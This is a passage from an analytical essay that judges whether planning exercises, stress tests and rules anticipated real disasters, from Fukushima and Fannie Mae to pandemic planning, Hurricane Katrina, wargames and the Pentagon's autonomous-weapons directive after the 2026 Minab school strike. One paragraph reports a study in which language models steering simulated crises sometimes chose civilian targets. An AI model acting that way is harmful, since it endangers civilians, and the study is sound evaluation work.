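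At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami far above the design height flooded the emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise well above the design height, but it commissioned more research instead of building higher defences. Japanese guidelines had made things worse because they covered only a short loss of power. Designers did not have to plan for a long one, since repair crews were expected to restore the supply.

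### A stress test that two failing companies passed

A *stress test* calculates how much money a financial firm would lose in an imagined downturn, and so how much capital it needs to survive one. The United States required such a test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that by mid-2008 held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains why the test gave no warning of the companies' collapse.

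Congress ordered the test in 1992, and the regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, took almost a decade to finish it. Each company had to show every quarter that it could get through ten bad years with capital left. The regulator based the severity of those years on the worst regional losses it found on record, which came from loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Prominent economists concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged both insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

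The slump in the scenario was too mild, with house prices falling 11% from peak to trough compared with 18% in reality. The scenario also had prices rising for the first two and a half years, when new loans become more likely to fail.

The regulator's model was flawed as well as the scenario. Frame and colleagues gave the model the real path of house prices and interest rates, so that any remaining error had to come from the model. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, when the true figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. The regulator had built the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lending practices changed greatly. In the older data, a borrower with a deposit of less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one with a deposit of more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio had risen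 to 16.

Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half. If it had also included credit scores and similar information, it would have shown a shortage of capital a year before the collapse. If the scenario had also been the real fall in house prices, the warning would have come at the end of 2006, perhaps six months earlier still. Nobody could have known that fall in advance, but updating the model needed much less foresight. Frame and colleagues also point out that a scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it was worth.

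The test also covered only the companies' existing loans, while the loans that caused them to fail were mostly made in 2007 and 2008. Officials had debated in the 1990s whether to include future business and decided that the benefit did not justify the difficulty of predicting it.

The model stayed frozen partly because the law required the regulator to publish it in full, down to the individual parameters, so any real change meant a cumbersome revision of the rule. The law also set a cruder, flat minimum, which turned out to be stricter. For Freddie Mac, this minimum came to between 3.0% and 4.5% from 2003 to 2007, while the elaborate test never required as much as 2.0%.

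None of the five verdicts was designed for a rule that companies obeyed but that was too weak. "Missed" comes closest, because events showed that the model needed to be updated as the loans changed, and the rule kept the old model in place.

### Banks in 2009 and 2023

American regulators had more success in February 2009, when they tested the 19 largest banking groups against a deeper recession than the one already under way. Frame and colleagues report that observers widely found the results credible, and that the test reduced uncertainty about the banks' strength. A bank that lacked enough capital had to raise more, and the Treasury would provide it if private investors refused. The verdict is "right", with two reservations. Some of the credit belongs to the Treasury's money, because exposing weak banks without a remedy could have started a panic. The regulators also had an easier job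 than most scenario writers, since the crisis had already begun.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of rising interest rates, a danger that the Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios had left out. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. In the severe scenarios of the preceding years, a recession pushed rates down, which would have made the bonds worth more. The bank was not yet due for its first supervisory stress test, partly because regulators had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2019, but passing a test based on those scenarios would have shown little about its exposure to rising rates.

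Yet supervisors saw the problem without a scenario. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that they had identified weaknesses in how the bank managed its risks but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The requirement to manage interest-rate risk was sound, but it was not acted on.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The *Module 1 report* (2024) by Baroness Hallett, chair of the inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, makes it possible to judge the requirements in British pandemic planning one at a time. The plan ignored people who spread the virus without symptoms, and on that evidence alone it looks like a simple case of "missed".

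Britain's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic affected half the population and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease caused 2,000 casualties and killed 200. The health department had modelled the second on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 but barely reached Britain. Covid-19 matched neither scenario because it was a new disease on the scale of the influenza pandemic in the first.

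The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It treated mass illness as inevitable and set out plans to care for the sick and manage the deaths while encouraging healthy people to carry on as normal. Officials described the approach as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Nobody updated the strategy for nearly a decade, and ministers largely abandoned it in early 2020. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate".

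Hallett rejects some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to foresee, because the dangerous coronaviruses SARS and MERS had already appeared. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office, gave a better defence. She said it was unreasonable to plan for everything, and that her office did not have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. But much of what was needed against Covid-19, such as testing that could expand quickly, would have been useful against many diseases, so planners could have asked for it without predicting which disease would come.

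In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, in which an imaginary MERS outbreak grew from three patients to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. The participants wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and the briefing and the comparison were among those it did not complete. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS, and in January 2020 it was finding and isolating Covid-19 cases quickly.

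Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016, with more than 950 participants over three days. The government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded that UK preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope" with a severe pandemic, and suggested reviewing the 2011 strategy. However, the organisers set the exercise in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when it was too late to practise stopping the spread, and an exercise that starts that late will mostly produce requirements for dealing with the damage.

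Ministers discussed the findings in February 2017 and asked officials to consider more radical ways of limiting transmission, and whether people outside essential services should stay at home. The board that was supposed to follow up did not include either request in its work plan. It then did not meet for a year, partly because its staff were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that officials had completed only 8 of Cygnus's 22 recommendations by June 2020.

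Large-scale testing and contact tracing therefore count as "right but not acted on". A 2003 exercise on SARS had already stressed contact tracing and quarantine, so the idea was at least 16 years old. Rules for a compulsory national lockdown are a better example of "missed". George Osborne, a former finance minister, said nobody had thought of such a policy until China imposed one, and there were no guidelines on when to start a lockdown or what it should achieve.

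Preparing for one imagined emergency did help with another. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other work. Dowden had reason to defend that planning, but other evidence to the inquiry supports part of his claim by showing that it had increased stocks of critical medicines. No-deal planning also set back pandemic planning, although Hallett thinks that the follow-up to Cygnus would have finished late in any case.

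The UK government has since changed its crisis structures and published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues add that a 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and that, for the first time, critics were assigned to challenge it.

### Four months' warning in the United States

American officials rehearsed a pandemic much closer to Covid-19. Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise in August 2019 about a new strain of bird flu, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. According to HuffPost, in the script the virus began in China, international tourists spread it, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

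The health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as a dangerous strain appeared. The country could not make enough masks, syringes, medicines or vaccines, and could not import enough during a pandemic. States did not know how to ask for supplies, and several officials struggled to say how a law that lets the government direct factories would apply.

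All of this mattered within months, so the verdict is "right but not acted on". The planners deserve more sympathy than their British counterparts, though, because they had too little time to build a mask industry. The covering message is dated 9 December 2019, and doctors in Wuhan detected the first cluster of Covid-19 cases later that month. The confusion over who was in charge would have been quicker to fix, but the administration had done little about many of the lessons, according to New York Times reporting cited by HuffPost. Eric Holdeman, a former emergency manager in Washington state, complains that "lessons learned" nearly always end up as "lessons observed".

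The US report's handling instructions required readers to keep it in a locked container, and the public saw it only after a freedom of information request in 2020. In Britain, the association that represents local councils first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022. Councils can't use a document they have never seen to plan for quarantine, and voters can't complain that nobody has acted on it. Hallett recommends publishing a report within three months of each exercise and a plan of action within six. The Fannie Mae test shows that openness has a drawback when officials must reopen a rule to change a number, but publishing a list of lessons does not have this drawback.

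### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

Emergency planners had worried about New Orleans for years, because the city lies below sea level behind levees that would trap floodwater. After a near miss in 1998, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in August 2000 to pay for a plan. The money for an exercise arrived in 2004. *Hurricane Pam* (2006), a chapter by the Senate's investigators, describes what followed. It is named after the fictional storm in the exercise.

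With only weeks to spare, the planners used the exercise to write the plan, although exercises normally test a plan that already exists. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies worked through a simulated storm that flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left hundreds of thousands in need of rescue. By early August they had a 120-page draft.

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. It killed far fewer people than the scenario had predicted, but the scenario had included the flooding, the stranded residents and the failing hospitals. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report, called the scenario "prescient". The quality of the scenario is little guide to the quality of the requirements, however, which fared very differently.

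The clearest success was the plan for *contraflow*, which turns both sides of a motorway into outbound lanes. State officials revised it after the exercise, and about 1.2 million people got out in the 48 hours before the storm. The verdict is "right", but the success was not due to the exercise alone. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, officials also drew on earlier hurricanes, and Hurricane Ivan had caused enormous traffic jams in 2004.

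For people without cars, participants at a July 2005 workshop called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm hit. This requirement was very easy to check, but no level of government met it. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. Transport planning was less than 10% complete according to the workshop's notes, and the contractor delivered the draft transport plan two days before the storm. The requirement was right but not acted on, although 600 buses may have been too few, since one FEMA official had suggested 5,000 a day.

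Rescue teams tried another idea from the exercise, with mixed results. They carried people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground, where others were supposed to pick them up and take them to medical stations. Some of those stations worked well, but in other places nobody came for days, and survivors waited without food or water.

FEMA postponed one follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel, and the Senate's investigators thought that Louisiana should have paid for it. Earlier, the organisers had saved money by dropping a more basic part of the exercise, evacuation before the storm, reasoning that other plans already covered it. The House investigators asked whether a plan that left 300,000 people in a flooded city was acceptable. As in Exercise Cygnus, participants took the harm as given and planned for the aftermath.

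They also disagreed about what the draft required. Some local officials read it as a contract committing FEMA to deliver food, water and ice within two or three days. The contractor called it a guide that state and local officials would turn into detailed plans. A FEMA official said the state had failed to write those plans. Naming one responsible office for each task in the draft would have prevented much of this argument.

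### Do exercises improve real responses?

Among these cases, Katrina provides the best evidence that an exercise can help, but that evidence is mostly testimony. Many participants said that even the unfinished drafts were useful, and the Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, also states that officials used some of the concepts successfully. But the people who praised the exercise had taken part in it or, in the contractor's case, sold it, and there is no way to observe how the response in New Orleans would have gone without it.

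Comparing many exercises is hard because the records are poor. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that American agencies have no standard method for reviewing an exercise or a real emergency, and that fear of legal liability discourages candid reports. Hallett, who could compel documents and testimony and so had far better access than most researchers, found that British officials had become absorbed in holding exercises and writing reports instead of carrying out the recommendations. An exercise can't improve a response if nobody acts on its findings, however well it was run, so a fair comparison would have to separate those exercises from the rest.

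### Genetic engineering: rules for a hazard that did not appear

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the group feared that bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the safeguards to the estimated danger. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest work. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's biomedical research, based its 1976 guidelines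 on these ideas. At first the requirement for weakened bacteria was almost unworkable, because no suitable strain was ready and the first approved one was hard to grow.

Researchers then tested the fears directly. They found it very hard to make the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause disease. When they put the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, the DNA was much less infectious than the virus itself. From the end of 1978, the institutes relaxed the guidelines in stages, and the predicted outbreaks did not occur.

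The strictest requirements were therefore unnecessary for much of this work. The evidence for this is stronger than if the rules had stayed in place through years without accidents, because scientists studied the hazard and then removed the safeguards. The conclusion applies only to accidents with ordinary laboratory organisms. Laboratories still need strict containment for dangerous germs, and the Asilomar organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

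A rule that turns out to be unneeded can still have been a sensible precaution. In 1975 nobody could rule out a disaster from genetic engineering, and the rules became less burdensome as evidence came in because the National Institutes of Health could revise its guidelines without waiting for Congress. Fannie Mae's regulator had a rule that was hard to change and kept it for years after new evidence had made it outdated.

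### Where the failures came from

The table lists requirements specific enough to judge. The last column gives the main reason for each failure, although several had more than one.

| Requirement | Event | Verdict | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor containment building | Three Mile Island | Right | |
| Preparing operators for small leaks | Three Mile Island | Right but not acted on | Nobody passed on the warning |
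| Defences against a higher tsunami | Fukushima | Right but not acted on | The owner chose further study |
| Capital set by an up-to-date model of home loans | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Missed | Assumption that old loans predict new ones |
| Capital to survive a deeper recession | Bank test of 2009 | Right, with reservations | |
| Control of interest-rate risk | Silicon Valley Bank | Right but not acted on | Supervisors did not insist |
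| Testing and tracing on a large scale | Covid-19 in Britain | Right but not acted on | Nobody owned the task |
| Rules for a national lockdown | Covid-19 in Britain | Missed | Imagination |
| Emergency money and medical supplies | Covid-19 in the US | Right but not acted on | Too little time, and little action |
| Contraflow on motorways | Hurricane Katrina | Right | |
| 600 buses with drivers | Hurricane Katrina | Right but not acted on | Nobody arranged them |
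| Strictest containment for recombinant DNA | No outbreak | Unneeded | Overestimated hazard |

Half of the twelve were right but not acted on, and only one failure came mainly from a lack of imagination. These proportions are weak evidence about regulation in general, because most of the cases are famous disasters, and investigators went looking for ignored warnings. Still, the event itself was seldom a surprise. Planners had thought of a melted core, a housing slump, a pandemic and a flooded New Orleans.

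Assumptions inside the scenarios did more harm than the last column suggests, because they affected which findings seemed worth acting on. British officials who believed that nobody could stop a pandemic had little reason to pay for mass testing. Organisers who believed that other plans covered evacuation had no reason to count buses in 2004. Such assumptions are easy to overlook because they concern routine details, such as how fast repair crews work or whether interest rates fall in a recession. They are also easier to check than the scenario as a whole, since a planner can't find out when the next pandemic will start but can ask a bus company how many buses it has.

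A serious objection to the count of six is that exercises produce long lists, and after a disaster someone can nearly always find a relevant line in one of them. Cygnus produced 22 lessons and Alice 12 actions, and officials with limited money could not have known which would matter most. They could still have picked out testing, isolation, border controls and spare hospital capacity without hindsight, because these came up repeatedly in British exercises between 2003 and 2016. For the rest, a fairer test would score every line on a list, including those that turned out not to matter. Cygnus would be a good place to start, because its 22 lessons were written down well before Covid-19.

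## Military wargames and rules for autonomous weapons against events

British officials ran Exercise Cygnus once, whereas the US Naval War College played through an imaginary war with Japan more than a hundred times between 1919 and 1941, before the real war began. Supporters of wargaming have since cited those games as proof that it works.

### Twenty years of war with Japan

Students moved model ships across a floor that stood for the ocean, while umpires applied detailed rules for speed, gunfire and damage. The college taught mainly through games, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, and each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game" that usually followed all or part of the Navy's real plan for fighting Japan. In 1927 the college's president told students that what they were about to enact would shape the rest of their careers.

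The games helped change the plan. Early versions had the fleet sail straight across the Pacific to the Philippines and beat the Japanese navy in one major battle. In the games, fleets that tried this arrived damaged and short of fuel, thousands of miles from a dock that could repair them. By the mid-1930s planners preferred a slower advance, in which American forces would capture islands on the way and turn them into bases. The slower advance required things that anyone could check for, such as floating dry docks, supply ships, and troops who could land on a defended beach.

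The games also included large numbers of aircraft on both sides at a time when the Navy had one small aircraft carrier, the *Langley*. Joseph Reeves, an officer who studied and then taught at the college in the mid-1920s, concluded that a carrier's strength depended on how many planes it could get into the air at once. He then took command of the Navy's carrier aircraft, made the *Langley*'s crew launch and land planes much faster, and within a few years had roughly tripled the number it carried. The fleet also tested ideas in large exercises at sea almost every year, so the games were not the only source of such changes.

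Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet during the war, studied at the college in 1922 and 1923. In 1960 he told an audience there that, because of the games, nothing in the war had come as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. Sea History (2020) points out that Nimitz was playing to that audience. A Hoover Institution essay treats the remark as part of a myth that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well.

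The Japanese navy also surprised the Americans with its night fighting. It had trained hard for this, with torpedoes that had a far longer range than American officers thought possible, and it sank four Allied cruisers in one night off Savo Island in August 1942. The games usually built up to a duel between battleships, which rarely happened in the war. For most of the period, players used submarines mainly to scout and to attack warships, although American submarines later crippled Japan's economy by sinking its merchant ships.

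Pyke (2016) found the same pattern in American intelligence between the wars, which was accurate about Japan's weak strategic and industrial position but flawed about its tactics and technology. Pyke argues that the accurate part mattered far more, because the Americans were planning for a long war of attrition. They correctly identified the need for island bases and large groups of carrier aircraft, which were useful whichever torpedoes Japan had, but missed the need for defences against long-range torpedoes at night and against kamikaze attacks.

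Japan's navy also played wargames, but according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, its games between the wars became deterministic, and officers used insights from them as evidence. In the best-known story, about a May 1942 rehearsal of the Midway operation, an umpire's dice rolls sank two Japanese carriers, but the admiral in charge, Matome Ugaki, reduced the number of hits and later returned one of the ships to play. A month later, the Americans sank four Japanese carriers at Midway. The story comes mainly from Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval officer whose memoir historians have found unreliable on other points.

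If the story is true, Ugaki used the game to confirm a plan the navy had already chosen. The Newport games were more useful partly because a student who lost a fleet in a 1925 game did not threaten any real operation. The next class could try something else, so no single game had to settle a question.

### Vietnam in 1964 and the Gulf in 2002

In April and September 1964 the war-gaming office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, ran two games, Sigma I and Sigma II, to test whether gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Senior officials took part, and one team played the North. That team responded to each American step by sending more men south, and the American team drifted into a large ground war that it was not winning. The real bombing campaign began in March 1965, and by the end of 1968 the United States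 had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam.

The games therefore correctly showed a need to prepare for bombing to fail, but officials did not act on it. They had some respectable reasons. The North's players were Americans guessing at Hanoi's choices, two games is a very small sample, and Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, reportedly objected that the umpires had underrated air power. Sigma is also famous because its predictions came true, and pessimistic games that turned out wrong get little attention.

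But the games also produced a warning that nobody had to answer. Officials could have turned it into a rule without accepting that the players were right. For example, if the North had not reduced its support for the insurgency after three months of bombing, the rule could have required the president to review the policy before sending any ground troops. LeMay could have agreed to that, since anyone who expected the bombing to work would have expected the review to be unnecessary.

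Millennium Challenge 2002 tested new American ways of fighting in a war set in 2007. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, a country in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to intercept electronic messages, so his side used motorcycle couriers. It then attacked first, with missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation.

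The controllers put the ships back and continued, which was reasonable because thousands of people had come to practise the rest of the operation. But they also restricted Van Riper's side, which had to turn on radars where American aircraft could destroy them and was not allowed to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command in protest, and the official report later acknowledged that the restrictions had in effect scripted the ending. The exercise's leaders nevertheless said that it had supported the new concepts. In 2008 General James Mattis, who by then led the same command, told its staff to stop using one of those concepts, effects-based operations.

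Epstein cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, who argues that the umpire is the "dominant player" because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees. At Newport, many classes and umpires replayed the same war, so no single ruling mattered much. In 2002, one set of controllers shaped the only run. Its final result deserved little weight as a basis for requirements, but the early upset suggested an obvious requirement to protect ships near a hostile coast against many small attackers at once. Even that requirement needed checking, because defenders of the exercise argued that the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to shore.

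### A rule for weapons that mostly did not exist

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, a set of rules for autonomous weapons. Its definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on. A few such weapons already existed, mainly guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. But the rules also covered a much larger class that engineers had not yet built, which makes the directive one of the oldest oversight requirements for hypothetical AI systems.

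The 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept almost the same wording. It distinguishes weapons by what the operator still does:

| Kind of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| Autonomous, with a supervising operator | Can step in and stop an attack | Not required for defending bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or deployed drones against equipment such as missiles; otherwise required |
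| Autonomous, without a supervising operator | Activates the weapon | Required, unless it uses only non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment |

Every weapon in the table must go through realistic testing against opponents who adapt, including a search for unexpected behaviour. It must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or prompt the operator for input. Its controls must show clearly what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off. When engineers change the software, they must retest its safety features.

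The *senior review* has two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary responsible for buying weapons must approve it again. The first stage covers the design and test plans, and the second covers results, training and a completed legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need".

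Both stages apply the directive's best-known standard, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines more than a dozen terms, but not this one. The United States told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons and situations. This is sensible, since a gun that must stop a missile within seconds leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. However, an outside auditor has nothing to measure when checking whether a particular weapon met the standard.

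The exemptions reflect which systems existed in 2012 more than which systems had caused accidents. In 2003, heavily automated Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Defensive systems of this general kind can skip the senior review but must still meet the testing rules.

The revision changed little. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision set up a working group to support the reviewers. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it still left out cyber weapons, which Horowitz said other policies covered.

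### A review that apparently nobody needed

Officials seem to have used the senior review rarely, if at all. Breaking Defense quoted an earlier Pentagon statement that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. By early 2023, Pentagon officials gave more ambiguous answers.

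It is therefore too early to judge whether the review works. It may have been unneeded, because engineers did not build such weapons for a decade. Or it may have worked by discouraging such weapons, since a project manager could avoid two rounds of approval by keeping a person in charge of choosing targets. Records of weapons that designers changed or dropped to avoid the approvals would help show which explanation is right. A count of waivers would also help, and Congress has taken a step towards one. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a new provision on notification of waivers under the directive.

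### The first day of the war in Iran

The first large test of American rules for military AI involved Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it as a decision-support program that identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and that the number of targets reached 13,000 within a month.

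A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each target, because many worked in parallel and staff must have prepared many of the targets before the war. But the rate still indicates how much checking people had to do, and former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The US military had reportedly meant to hit a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), military investigators preliminarily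 found in March that American forces had carried out the strike.

AI has a larger role in later accounts of the mistake than in early ones. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and that it probably reflected a common human error in wartime. By September, Pentagon investigators were blaming faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The site had once been military, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

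Palantir rejects the blame. A spokesperson quoted by 凤凰网 said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. This is compatible with what the investigators reportedly found. Maven could have worked exactly as Palantir designed it while officers relied on it for a check Palantir had never promised. In that case the fault lies in the division of work, since nobody had made sure the age of the data was checked.

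Another account puts more of the blame on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for preparing targets. This is hard to reconcile with officers waiting for Maven to warn them, unless the warnings appeared in one program and the officers were relying on another.

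It is also uncertain what Maven did with the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a person made the final decision. The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote in late November. KEYT carried a CNN report that Central Command had held on to a first version since April.

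### Which rules applied at Minab

The accounts agree that the information was years old, and no public account describes a weapon that chose the school by itself. The missile was therefore not an autonomous weapon under the directive, and the directive did not require a senior review.

It is harder to say whether the directive covered Maven. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank them, which is close to what Maven does. But the directive excludes any system that is "not a weapon system". It uses the definition of that term in the department's dictionary, which is roughly a weapon together with the equipment, people and services it needs to work. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of that equipment, but the more natural reading is that the directive does not cover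 a program that serves a whole headquarters and fires nothing.

If the directive did not cover Maven, its most relevant duty did not apply. That duty requires reviewers to verify, before troops receive an autonomous weapon, that someone is monitoring changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could lead to failures. The check is meant to keep a machine from acting on data that no longer matches the world. The directive requires it only for weapons that choose their own targets, although a person who relies on a machine's suggestion can make the same mistake.

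Requirements outside the directive are also relevant to the strike. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths through more detailed planning, maps of civilian sites, and investigations after strikes. Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint* reports that the Trump administration abandoned that work before the war. Critics had said that commanders already followed the laws of war and that extra reviews made forces less effective. The maps were meant to help planners find errors such as a school on a list of military targets, though better maps might not have saved this school.

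| Requirement | Position on 28 February 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels" of human judgment | In force for weapons, with no definition that an outsider could check | Closest to unworkable |
| Monitoring of changes in data for targeting software | Required only for autonomous weapons | Missed |
| Re-checking old intelligence before a strike | Software displayed warnings, and staff ignored them, according to CNN's sources | Right but not acted on, if the sources are correct |
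| Mapping civilian sites | Planned in 2022, then reportedly abandoned | Right but not acted on |

The verdict on human judgment is the most debatable, because three senior officials who compare a weapon's design with its intended use might apply the standard well. But at Minab, an officer who approved the target after a glance at the screen exercised some judgment, and the directive gives no way to decide whether it was enough.

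"Missed" also needs a qualification, because people had noticed the general problem. Before the war, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) warned that debates about autonomous weapons risked overlooking software that advises commanders. Drinkall had three language models direct countries through 90 simulated crises and found that all three sometimes chose civilian targets. Their averages ranged from 0.90 to 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. Drinkall proposed tests of this kind before armed forces adopt a model. Such tests would measure what a model chooses when it has correct information, so they could not have revealed that a file on an Iranian naval base was out of date.

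Accuracy tests have the same limit. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old. Higher accuracy would help, but even a system that recognised every building perfectly would have been wrong about Minab if it used a picture from before the school opened.

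### Rewriting the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Regular review is a good way to keep rules current, provided that the new version is no weaker than the last. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the dangers of a rapid update and asked what would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

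CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. People still apply the term to drones and missiles, while software increasingly decides what those weapons attack. CSIS would therefore include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would prepare the directive for systems that are probably coming, but it would not clearly have covered Maven at Minab, where a person apparently approved the target. CSIS also suggests a wider test that would apply the directive to any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a death. That could cover Maven, although officials would have to decide whether a recommendation counts as an action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* prefers a more modest update.

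A bill from two other senators avoids part of this dispute. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would require the department to review and verify "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so a program could require review even if it did not count as a weapon.

A rule that doesn't define AI could also have prevented the failure at Minab. An invented example might read: *nobody may approve a strike on a fixed site unless a named officer has compared the target file with an image taken in the past 90 days.* This would apply equally to a target list that Maven produced and one that an analyst typed. It would also slow down a campaign that strikes a thousand targets in a day, and commanders would want exceptions. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command tightened its procedures after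 the strike and began using AI to verify more of its intelligence. These measures may well be useful, but they were not set in advance.

The weapons imagined when the directive was written in 2012 are getting closer. CSIS writes that Russia already uses fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, but also that nobody has yet built a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it. If the command buys drones that choose their own targets, the senior review will finally be needed.

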